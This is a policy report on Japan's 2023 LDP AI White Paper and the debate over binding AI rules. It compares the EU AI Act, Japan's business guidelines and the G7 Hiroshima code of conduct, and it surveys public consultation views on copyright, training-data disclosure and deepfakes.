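# Japan's 2023 AI White Paper and the Dispute over Binding AI Rules

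## What the 2023 white paper proposed

*The AI White Paper: Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI* is a policy proposal that Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The LDP governed Japan at the time and leads the government in 2026. A project team of LDP members of parliament wrote the paper with help from outside lawyers. Most of the recommendations are meant to spread AI faster through research, ministries and companies. In a shorter part on regulation, the team asked the government to study binding law for three kinds of serious risk. Many people nonetheless remember the paper as the start of a light-rules policy, and Japan had still not settled the question of binding rules in November 2026.

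Lawyers divide the available tools into soft law and hard law. Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes that no court or agency can enforce directly. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it works through voluntary compliance, social norms and reputation. Hard law means statutes and regulations that create legal duties, usually with penalties. Japan prefers soft law but also amends existing laws sector by sector when a risk calls for it, as NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* explains. Outsiders sometimes mistake this preference for a hands-off policy.

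### From project team to party policy

The LDP set up its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs on 3 February 2023, inside the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society. Taira Masaaki chaired the team and Shiozaki Akihisa was its executive director; both were members of the lower house. The team had a full draft by 30 March. That draft, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is stamped "strictly confidential", but Sanbe (2023) directed readers to the published text the same day in *AI White Paper*, a notice from one contributor's law firm. The final version followed in April. Its recommendations, as given in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), match the March draft almost word for word; one of the few changes replaced "language bias" with "data bias".

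A party paper binds nobody outside the party, but it matters because the cabinet, by informal practice, submits a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, only after the governing party has approved it, as Park (2025) describes in *Recent Intraparty Dynamics in the Predominance of the Japanese Executive Branch*. The bill must pass the policy divisions of the party's Policy Research Council, then that council's board, and then the General Council. In return, the party's members must vote for it. From 2013 to 2023 the Diet passed an average of 93.1% of government bills within a single session, so most of the argument takes place inside the party. Ministry officials often briefed senior figures in the party's divisions before they briefed their own minister, according to the Tokyo Foundation, a think tank.

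Park adds that the early months of 2023 were a good time for such a team because Prime Minister Kishida Fumio had to compromise with ordinary members on major policies. His faction had about 45 members, while the largest had close to 100. Abe Shinzo, prime minister from 2012 to 2020, had seldom needed to make such compromises.

The white paper contained no bill, so it went through only part of this process. Taira announced on social media that the Policy Research Council had approved it, together with a companion paper on blockchain-based services, and that both were now LDP policy. *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy* (nishio, 2023), a machine-translated repost of a party news item, says the team handed both papers to Kishida at his official residence on 9 May. The government could then adopt the recommendations, change them or take no action. Such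 handovers are routine. *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025* (Digital Agency, 2025) records that Taira, by then digital minister, received a proposal from the same party headquarters in May 2025.

### Who the team heard

An exhibit at the back of the draft lists seven hearings.

| Date in 2023 | Theme | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Sanbe Hiroyuki, lawyer |
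| 17 February | Japan's strategy | Matsuo Yutaka, University of Tokyo; Ataka Kazuto, Keio University and Z Holdings |
| 22 February | Regulation in the new era | A trade association for AI contract-review technology; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | Progress and problems of AI; risk and governance | Ito Joichi, Chiba Institute of Technology; Oshiba Kojin, Robust Intelligence |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Kitano Hiroaki, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Nishikawa Toru, Preferred Networks |
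| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Hasida Koiti, University of Tokyo |
| 23 March | World trends | Ito Ren, Stability AI |

The list consists of officials, professors and technology companies, with no artists, publishers, consumer organisations, trade unions or human rights groups. The team heard nobody who spoke for employees, although the paper's opening pages quote Matsuo's view that AI will probably affect nearly all existing white-collar work, and the team later expected some movement of workers between jobs. On the day set aside for regulation, the only speakers from outside the government came from an industry association.

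The exhibit lists the speakers' names and themes but does not record what they argued. This is consistent with the party's usual practice. In the LDP's *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言*, outside advisers called "reverse mentors" complained that the party does not disclose who speaks at its digital policy meetings or what they say, and publishes almost no materials.

A second exhibit lists the members of the working group that helped sort the issues and write the text. Four of the five were lawyers: Sanbe Hiroyuki of Atsumi & Sakai, Okada Atsushi of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Tonomura Keiji of Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, and Koyano Masaharu, who ran the group's secretariat. The fifth, Kudo Takuya, came from the consultancy McKinsey. Sanbe had also spoken at the first hearing.

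Several of these people also advised the government. Matsuo, Ataka and Kitano had all sat on the council that drew up Japan's AI principles in 2019, with Kitano as vice-chair. In May 2023 the government created an AI Strategy Council, according to a timeline by CSIS (2025), an American think tank. The council's *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional list of issues, shows Matsuo as chair and Kitano and Okada as members. It was issued on 26 May, 17 days after Kishida received the white paper. Ministers and party members were therefore hearing from some of the same advisers that spring, though this does not prove that the government followed the party's text.

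### A plan to catch up

In the first chapter, the team argues that Japan needs a new national strategy because the technology has changed and Japan is behind. The change they describe is the arrival of foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad, general data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind.

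The team cited several figures to show Japan's lag. Japan came 29th of 63 countries in the digital competitiveness ranking that the Swiss business school IMD published in September 2022, and last on some items, including the use of data. Japan accounted for 1.5% of authors at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, compared with 45% for China and 21% for the United States. About 21% of Japanese firms had adopted AI, compared with 44% of American firms. Meanwhile, the United States had announced $2.6 billion for shared computing power and data, and Britain had announced £900 million for supercomputing, with the aim of developing a British language model.

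Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. CVPR covers only computer vision, and the next chapter lists face recognition and object identification, both part of that field, as areas where Japanese companies were competitive. One of the surveys behind the claims about business adoption dated from 2018. The general picture has held up, though. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, a summary of a later AI bill, ranks Japan 12th in the world for private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States, and reports that 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans.

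The government had updated its AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter in a wider innovation strategy. The team asked the government to draw up a full new strategy urgently. It also asked for a "command tower", a central body with the staff to run AI policy.

Many of the experts had agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model in the short term with domestic resources alone. In the second chapter, the team therefore recommended that Japanese firms and researchers first build applications on foreign models and learn from doing so, while the state continued to fund basic research and the training of engineers at home. That summer, Shiozaki used the image of the Yamato, the giant Japanese warship that American aircraft sank in 1945, to explain the party's approach to a "Japanese ChatGPT". His explanation appeared in a CNET Japan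 item, which nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore* reproduces. A draft of the government's 2023 innovation strategy still promised support for domestic models, according to Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*.

Shortages of data and computing power stood in the way. Japan's universal health insurance had produced high-quality medical records, but in incompatible formats, and foreign image generators drew Japanese scenes badly because their training data held too little about Japan. The team wanted the state to archive public data in a form that foundation models could use, set rules for passing it to third parties, and lead the creation of Japanese-language text collections. On computing power, the draft cited research in which the performance of foundation models jumped once training used between 10^22 and 10^24 arithmetic operations, a scale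 that few organisations anywhere could pay for. It proposed a shared national facility, modelled on an existing public AI cloud at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and more support for the design of advanced chips.

The third chapter covers the government's own use of AI. It proposed that ministries immediately start several pilot projects, such as drafting ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, helping to draft laws, analysing statistics, writing minutes, checking application forms for gaps, and answering citizens' questions about rules. A specialist team inside the government would collect what worked and help other offices to copy it. For cities, the white paper proposed looser conditions in the special zones where the state relaxes regulations. The existing "super city" zones had to offer advanced services in roughly five fields, and the white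 paper suggested that an AI project in one or two could deserve the same support.

The fourth chapter is milder on private business. It recommends a quick study of how foundation models will affect Japanese industries, help for small firms that need to move to cloud computing, retraining for workers, and a chief digital officer in organisations above a certain size. It also raises the possibility of guidelines, "if necessary", on how companies govern their own use of AI, which would encourage experimentation as well as control risk.

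### The passages on binding law

The second section of the first chapter questions Japan's reliance on non-binding AI rules. According to the white paper, Japan had held since 2019 that AI called for a non-regulatory and non-binding framework. To avoid hindering innovation, officials had imposed as little law as possible and had developed soft law with industry. Now foundation models were entering society at a speed nobody had expected, and the premises of that policy were shifting. The paper warned that a large gap between Japan's rules and the international debate would probably isolate the Japanese AI market. The LDP's English summary, *The AI White Paper* (2023), concluded that it was "time to reassess the distance" from European and American regulation.

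The 2019 stance has a narrower origin than this account suggests. The phrase "non-regulatory, non-binding framework", in the Cabinet Office's English text, comes from the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. It occurs there once, in a short passage on principles that developers and businesses should set for themselves. The passage expresses hope for a quick international consensus on such principles and calls for countries to share the results within that framework. It does not deal with domestic legislation. Elsewhere, the document calls for flexible and effective governance that draws on companies' voluntary efforts as well as on law.

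However, the team's account was a fair description of practice. The economy ministry had issued a report on AI governance in 2021 and guidelines on carrying out the principles in January 2022. Japan had no general AI statute, though separate laws covered fields such as medicine and transport.

The fifth chapter returns to the point and sorts the risks that foreign lawmakers were addressing into three types:

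- **Human rights, health and safety.** The examples include AI in crime, the exploitation of children or disabled people, state surveillance of citizens and breaches of privacy.
- **National security.** Here the team listed military use, cyberattacks, the leak of data and technology abroad, disinformation, and AI products with hidden spying functions.
- **Interference in democratic processes.** This type covers foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of machine-written comments on draft laws.

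The team warned that if Japan deliberately chose a regulatory framework entirely different from those of Europe and America, the risks would come to outweigh the benefits. The party's English translation says this would happen "in the near future", but the Japanese word, *izure*, means something looser, like "sooner or later". The team gave three reasons: AI products increasingly crossed borders, the leading foundation models were mostly American and European platforms, and security risks such as military use were growing.

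Two of these grounds are about trade and technological dependence. The team argued for binding rules largely to keep Japan compatible with larger markets, which puts its case closer to the rest of the paper than it first appears. It did not argue that Japanese citizens were suffering harms outside the reach of existing law. The case also depended on the team's belief that the European Union, then drafting its AI Act, and the United States, where members of both parties were considering bills, were moving towards compatible laws. If one of them did not legislate, Japan would no longer have a single "Europe and America" standard to match.

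Despite its warning, the white paper recommended only that the government analyse the rules under discussion in the EU, the United States, China and elsewhere, and carry out a concrete study of areas where it may need "measures including legal regulation", such as serious human rights violations, national security and undue interference in democratic processes. The wording implies that some areas will probably need such measures. But the paper proposed no prohibitions or penalties, set no deadline, and did not name a regulator or a ministry to do the work. It called for the new strategy and guidance for schools "urgently" and the pilot projects "immediately", but used no such word for the study of binding law. It also recommended that Japan take an active part in international rule-making, including at that year's G7 summit, which Japan was to host and where the Hiroshima AI Process began.

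The chapter's second section contains its proposals for deregulation. Many Japanese laws still required paper documents, visual inspection or a person on site, and the Digital Agency was already revising them in bulk. The team wanted that work to go further with the help of AI. It also wanted faster and simpler use of two existing procedures: the regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm try out a new business under relaxed rules, and the "grey zone" system, which lets a firm ask whether a planned business is legal. The team complained that new AI businesses often ran into vested interests and political friction.

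In the same section, the white paper argues that technology moves too fast for hard law alone to cover every gap, so the state should combine it with guidelines and standards that it can update quickly. The white paper therefore assumes that some hard law will exist. Copyright was the only topic on which the team proposed guidelines and no study of legislation, and the team treated it as a question of interpretation separate from government regulation. The chapter ends with proposals to include AI literacy in the school curriculum and to issue early guidance on whether pupils may use language models.

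The team behind the white paper regarded the 2019 policy as a growing liability and warned that purely voluntary rules could cut Japan off from its main partners. That warning is hard to reconcile with an "AI-first" reading of the white paper as a defence of such rules. The reading does have support in the second, third and fourth chapters and in the passages on deregulation, and only one of the 30 recommendations is for a study of binding law.

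Early readers with an interest in AI adoption emphasized the parts of the white paper that suited them. On 5 May 2023, four days before Kishida received the paper, the software industry group BSA (2023) praised it for encouraging the use of AI and, in the same paragraph, endorsed Japan's support for voluntary efforts by industry. A year later, the LDP project team's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) called the team's first paper "The Big Bang of AI in Japan."

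## Japan's guidelines, the EU AI Act and the G7 Hiroshima Process

The white paper warned Japan against diverging too far from European and American rules. The EU has since passed the binding law that the project team expected, while Japan still relies mainly on guidelines and sector laws. Both support the voluntary code that came out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

### How the EU AI Act works

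The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses are the next level and carry most of the duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry disclosure duties, and the Act imposes no duties on the remaining systems.

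A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in a list called Annex III, which covers fields such as education, credit and employment. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Before the sale, the provider must:

1. set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and check the training data for errors and bias;
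2. write technical documentation and instructions, and build the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it;
3. test its accuracy, robustness and security;
4. assess whether the system meets the requirements, sign a declaration to that effect and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity;
5. register the system in an EU database, if it is on the Annex III list.

An outside body must assess some products, but for most uses in Annex III the provider does its own assessment. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duties, such as following the instructions and assigning a competent person to supervise the system.

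The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, roughly what the white paper called foundation models. Their providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Extra duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Unless the provider rebuts this presumption, it must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

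A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. According to Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) in *Global AI Governance Overview*, a company that signs the code writes a risk framework, gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, and keeps a model off the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The EU therefore also uses soft law, but backs it with a statute.

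Article 99 of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches by providers and deployers. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A vendor with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million for breaching its provider duties, and a small one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000. National authorities impose most of these fines, while the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

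Much of this system is not yet in operation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by the time of that update. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending law.

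| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | In force since 2 February 2025; since the 2026 amendment, companies need only take measures to support it |
| General-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
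| Disclosure, including the marking of synthetic content | In force since 2 August 2026; generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

### How Japan's guidelines work

Japan has no general list of high-risk uses. A company first checks the laws of its own field and those on privacy, copyright and consumer protection, then consults the AI Guidelines for Business. The economy and communications ministries published these guidelines in April 2024, merging three earlier documents, and update them as the technology changes.

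Under Japan's guidelines, a company first identifies whether it is a developer, provider or business user of AI. It then applies ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The ministries that issued the guidelines expect effort in proportion to risk, so a company should work out what harm its system could do, set goals, assign responsibility to named managers, check the results and revise its methods. Annexes give examples and checklists. The ministries also ask developers of the most advanced systems to follow the G7's Hiroshima code.

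Nobody certifies that companies follow Japan's guidelines, and companies that don't follow them are not fined. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 did not change that, since it contains no penalties. Companies that comply do so because a ministry that oversees them expects it, a customer requires it by contract, or they fear a scandal.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Japanese guideline for government procurement of generative AI. Suppliers must complete check sheets on conformity and testing, and the system is verified before release and again after a major model update. The requirements are worded as mandatory, but they apply only to companies that sell to the government.

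### One product under both systems

Under the EU Act, software that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description is a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, applies this classification even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. A program that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is not subject to the high-risk duties.

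The vendor would have to complete the five steps above, including checks for bias against women or disabled applicants. It could carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no official would need to approve the software before it went on sale. The employer would have to assign someone to oversee the software and tell applicants that it was in use. A rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority. That authority could demand the documentation, order corrections, take the product off the market and start proceedings for a fine. If the vendor had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office would generally supervise the software instead.

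In December 2026, however, the vendor does not yet have to do most of this. The hiring rules start a year later, and software already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The vendor must already leave out any feature that infers applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, since the Commission reads the workplace ban as covering recruitment. Laws against discrimination also apply, as does EU data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a score can itself be such a decision if its user relies on it heavily.

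In Japan, the vendor would consult the AI Guidelines for Business, look for unfair bias, explain the limits of the ranking to its customers and advise them to keep a person involved. These steps would be voluntary, while the binding rules come from older laws and fall largely on the employer. The Employment Security Act limits the personal information that recruiters may collect about applicants, and under the labour ministry's guidance on that law, recruiters should in principle not collect details such as family origin or beliefs. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act forbids sex discrimination in hiring. Privacy law binds any business that handles applicants' data, including the vendor if it processes the CVs.

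Labour bureaus and the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, usually enforce these laws by first giving guidance or recommending a correction, then taking harsher measures if the company refuses. The ministry may publish the name of an employer that ignores a recommendation on sex discrimination, and defying a privacy order is a crime. But if the software ranked applicants unfairly without breaking one of these laws, no authority could punish the vendor for departing from the AI guidelines.

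A 2019 case illustrates the method. Recruit Career, which ran the job site Rikunabi, had used students' browsing records to predict how likely each was to turn down a job offer, and sold the scores to dozens of employers. The privacy regulator issued recommendations and the Tokyo Labour Bureau gave guidance. Recruit Career closed the service amid public criticism and paid no fine. The Diet tightened the privacy law in 2020, partly in response. Officials and bad publicity ended the practice quickly, but the officials were acting on a breach of existing law.

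The EU AI Act may also apply to a company outside the EU if its tool assesses job candidates based there, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*. A Japanese vendor with European customers would then need the EU paperwork regardless of Japanese law. This supports the white paper's point about cross-border products, though not necessarily its concern about isolation. Schwab and colleagues recount an argument that a vendor can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full documentation only for Europe, which costs little once the model exists. If that is right, Japanese firms can reach the European market without a matching Japanese law. The argument is weaker where EU rules require changes to the model itself.

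### Do the guidelines have any force?

One objection to the Japanese system is that a company can ignore a guideline. An August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues offers some evidence against this, though less than a quick reading suggests. The five researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They recorded every provision on four matters: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and serious incident reporting. When the collection closed on 30 July 2026, it held 101 documents and 382 provisions.

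On paper, the objection holds, because none of Japan's 25 provisions was in binding law. They covered all four matters, but the two on incident reporting applied only to public bodies and their suppliers. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body founded in February 2024, had no enforcement powers, and neither did any other safety or evaluation institute in the study.

The contrary evidence comes from a Japanese expert, whom the researchers interviewed along with experts in Canada and Chile to check their findings. The Japanese interviewee said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. The government issued guidance that named no company, but everybody knew which supplier it meant, and pressure came through sourcing, bidding and procurement.

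This is one anonymous person's account of business culture. The researchers did not survey companies or measure compliance, and they state that their method cannot show whether companies treat a duty that looks weak as binding. The example is also an easy case for the theory, because telecoms operators need licences and deal constantly with their ministry. The researchers did not choose the twenty jurisdictions at random, so their totals do not describe the rest of the world.

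The account is still plausible, because the study found something similar in the United Arab Emirates, where a reviewer noted that banks follow the central bank's AI guidance because they could lose their licences if they ignored it. The researchers conclude that a company's relationship with the body issuing a document can matter more than the document's wording. In the hiring example, this suggests that a Japanese recruitment agency would take the labour ministry's guidance seriously, because it needs a licence from the ministry. A small software firm with no licence or public contracts would have much less to fear, and a foreign developer with no office in Japan would have even less. The force of the guidelines probably varies widely between companies, and nobody outside the ministries can easily tell who is complying.

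### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 countries were already divided over binding rules when Japan took the presidency in 2023. The EU, which takes part in G7 meetings alongside its largest members, was negotiating its AI Act, while the United States and Japan leaned towards voluntary measures. The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. They endorsed risk-based AI policies, adopted a plan to make different countries' tools for trustworthy AI work together, and agreed to discuss generative AI further.

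At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, G7 leaders told their ministers to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to set up the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year. The leaders listed governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics, and accepted that members might choose different policy instruments to reach the same goal.

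In early July 2023, Reuters reported that Japan was leaning towards softer AI rules than the EU's, citing an official close to the deliberations, and linked this to Japan's hopes for economic growth and advanced chips. Two weeks later it reported that EU officials had been urging governments in at least ten Asian countries, including Japan, to follow the EU's example, and that the response had been lukewarm. The reports rely partly on unnamed officials, but they are consistent with what Japan did next.

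On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code asks developers to:

- test for risks before and after release, including through attempts to make the system fail;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents;
- protect their models against theft and misuse;
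- help users to recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks;
- protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is voluntary and lets each jurisdiction decide how to implement these actions, so the EU could back similar duties with fines and Japan could write them into guidelines. Neither had to give up its position to sign, which helps explain how the G7 finished the work in five months. For the same reason, the agreement did not settle the white paper's question about binding law.

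To find out whether companies kept to the code, the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. It is a public questionnaire in seven parts, covering topics such as risk assessment, security and incident handling. Companies write their own answers and the OECD publishes them, with no audit or penalty. By September 2025 the OECD had reports to analyse from 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese firms. In November 2026 a Japanese working group proposed counting such reports as legal reports.

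Governments joined more readily than companies. In May 2024, Kishida launched a Friends Group for countries that support the process, which began with 49 countries and regions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied in 2026 belonged to it. Membership is a poor indicator of a country's domestic law, since the group includes both EU members and countries with no binding AI rules.

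### How much the white paper contributed

Japan used its G7 presidency for rule-making, as the white paper had urged. Kishida received the paper on 9 May, ten days before the summit opened, and the leaders' list of topics included disinformation, a concern the paper had also raised.

The timing weakens any larger claim of influence, because the digital ministers had met and agreed to discuss generative AI before the handover. Earlier influence is still possible. The draft had existed since 30 March, and the Digital Agency, whose minister was one of the three Japanese chairs at Takasaki, had taken part in two of the project team's hearings in February. Officials could have used the team's ideas in preparing for the meeting, but they could just as well have given the team ideas that the ministries already held.

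Japanese ministries had held some of the white paper's ideas for years. The communications ministry proposed shared principles for AI development when Japan hosted the G7's technology ministers in 2016, and Japan presided over the G20 when it adopted AI principles in 2019. With ChatGPT in the news, the government would probably have put AI on the agenda of its 2023 G7 presidency even without a party paper. Other G7 members also shaped the result. In May 2023 the EU and the United States announced work on their own voluntary code, and in July the White House obtained promises from leading American developers on outside testing, security and watermarks. The G7's October code covers many of the same subjects.

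Shiozaki and his colleagues on the project team are valuable witnesses to what ministers read and discussed that spring, but they also have an interest in the paper's reputation. Their account would be stronger if a government or G7 document cited the white paper or adopted a proposal found only there. The call for Japanese leadership at the G7 was not unique to the white paper, since the ministries wanted the same thing. Its request for a study of binding law was more distinctive, but the October documents did not commit any G7 member to such a study. The evidence therefore supports the view that the party and the government agreed on Japan's role abroad, and perhaps that one encouraged the other, but not the claim that the white paper produced the Hiroshima AI Process.

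## Who in Japan wanted binding rules, and who opposed them

The white paper's project team had not heard from artists, publishers or consumer advocates, who made their case to the government later. They did not all want the same law. Creators and publishers were concerned about the works that developers use to train AI, consumer advocates about false information, and many private citizens about sexual deepfakes. Business groups mostly accepted some legal duties but resisted penalties and broad disclosure.

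Many of these positions come from a single public consultation. In July 2024 the government set up a study group under its AI Strategy Council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. The council and the study group (together, "the panel") published a draft report that December. They proposed to rely on existing law and guidelines, and to legislate only where companies' voluntary efforts were unlikely to work.

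### What the public asked for

The panel took comments from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and received 4,557. According to the secretariat's summary, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 of them, and 38 companies and associations sent the other 340. Individuals wrote most often about the choice between law and soft law, the subject of 23% of their comments. Many argued that existing law and guidelines were not enough and that Japan needed a law with penalties. They also asked for compulsory disclosure of training data, watermarks against deepfakes, and a place for rights holders among the panel's members and witnesses.

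The last request had some basis. The members present at the panel's final meeting, on 4 February 2025, included the head of Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists, but nobody from a rights holders' association. The only manga artist on the attendance list, Akamatsu Ken, attended as a parliamentary vice-minister of education.

The 93% figure does not mean that 93% of the public, or even of the comments, favoured regulation. People choose whether to answer a consultation, and an illustrator who feels robbed is more likely to write than a contented ChatGPT user. The secretariat edited the comments and did not count how many were for or against penalties. Some individuals leaned against regulation. One asked the government not to obstruct competition in the domestic market, and another complained that opponents of AI were abusing companies online for adopting it.

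Surveys are a better guide to general opinion. For a study published in 2023, the consultancy KPMG questioned about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. The Cabinet Office gives these results for four of them:

| Share who agreed | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |
| Current rules and laws are enough to use AI safely | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |

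Japanese respondents' support for regulation, at 77%, was near the middle of the 17 countries, but their confidence in existing rules, at 13%, was the lowest, as the panel's interim report points out.

In a 2024 survey, GLOCOM, a research centre at the International University of Japan, asked 4,000 people what they wanted from the government and let them choose several answers. The most popular answer, chosen by 66%, was stronger legal measures against AI misuse and AI-related crime. That answer could appeal both to people who want the police to catch more fraudsters and to people who want fines for developers. These surveys show support for more law, but not for any particular kind. In 2025 the Cabinet Office used the KPMG figures to argue for an AI bill that contained no penalties.

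### Copyright and training data

The copyright dispute centres on Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018. It lets anyone use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. A company that copies a million novels to extract statistical patterns is generally not enjoying them in this sense, as a person reading for the story would be, and the article gives data analysis as an example of permitted use. The permission covers commercial developers and requires no payment, but it does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

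In March 2024 a subcommittee at the Agency for Cultural Affairs published its interpretation of these limits. A developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works needs permission, because one purpose of the training is enjoyment. Copyright does not protect a style as such, so an illustrator usually cannot object merely because a model has learned to draw in a similar manner. To prove that a generated image infringes copyright, the owner must show that it is similar to the existing work and that whoever made it relied on that work.

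The agency explained the law without changing it, which was also the white paper's approach to copyright. The rights holders who answered the consultation wanted more, but their demands varied:

- **The newspaper association, Nihon Shimbun Kyokai,** asked for stronger copyright protection and a duty on AI companies to disclose training data. It pointed to EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of training under certain conditions, and to the US Justice Department's request that websites be able to keep their content out of Google's search answers.
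- **The Recording Industry Association of Japan** wanted developers to keep records of the works they used, and a set procedure through which the people affected could quickly obtain them.
- **NAFCA, a federation for animation and film,** asked the panel to list the suppliers of training data among the main parties in AI, alongside developers, providers and users. It wrote that Japan was leading the world in giving away its own people's rights, while the government called content a core industry.
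- **Some individuals** wanted criminal penalties for training on works without permission.

JASRAC, which licenses music and collects royalties for songwriters, also took part in the consultation.

A disclosure duty would leave Article 30-4 intact and help copyright owners enforce their existing rights. An opt-out would narrow the article, and a general consent requirement would largely reverse it. One individual argued for going beyond disclosure on the grounds that lawsuits are expensive and uncommon in Japan, so many victims would give up.

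Developers responded mainly to the demand for disclosure. Amazon urged the government to be cautious about requiring it, and the software industry group BSA opposed a requirement where the information might include trade secrets or endanger privacy or security. The accounting software company Yayoi feared that broad disclosure would discourage development. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a full list of sources can reveal how a company built its model. It is a weaker objection to the recording industry's request, which was for access through a procedure, not publication of everything.

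Companies were also divided on whether rights holders should be able to refuse AI training on their works. SoftBank asked for standards that would let rights holders signal a refusal in machine-readable form, such as a website's robots.txt file. One view the secretariat listed from companies less than five years old was that a right to forbid training would naturally create a market for training data.

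The panel responded by adding training data transparency to the subjects that a future government guideline should consider. In 2026 an expert panel largely approved draft guidelines on generative AI and intellectual property, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. The government asks companies, including foreign ones that serve Japan, to publish an overview of the programs that collect their data and to avoid pirate sites. It also asks them to tell rights holders, on request and under certain conditions, whether a work is in the training data. For example, a rights holder could ask after finding a similar AI-generated work online and starting to prepare a lawsuit.

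This answer could matter in court, because the Agency for Cultural Affairs considers that judges will usually presume reliance if the work was in the training data, even if the user had never seen it. The draft therefore meets part of the recording industry's request. However, the guidelines are not binding, companies need not reveal trade secrets, and a company that does not comply only has to explain why. The guidelines also do not help an artist who objects to the training itself, because a developer can admit to using the work and still be within Article 30-4.

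### Deepfakes, false information and existing law

Most individuals who wrote about deepfakes were concerned about ordinary victims. They described pornographic fakes and threats against artists, and one wanted AI services to block sexual images of specific people even for private use. NAFCA, whose field includes voice acting, raised the issue of people's voices being used without consent in pornography or defamation. Japanese courts recognise a right of publicity, but it mainly protects the commercial value of celebrities. NAFCA therefore asked the government to consider new rights that would cover everyone. The recording industry wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content and a duty to disclose who had made a deepfake.

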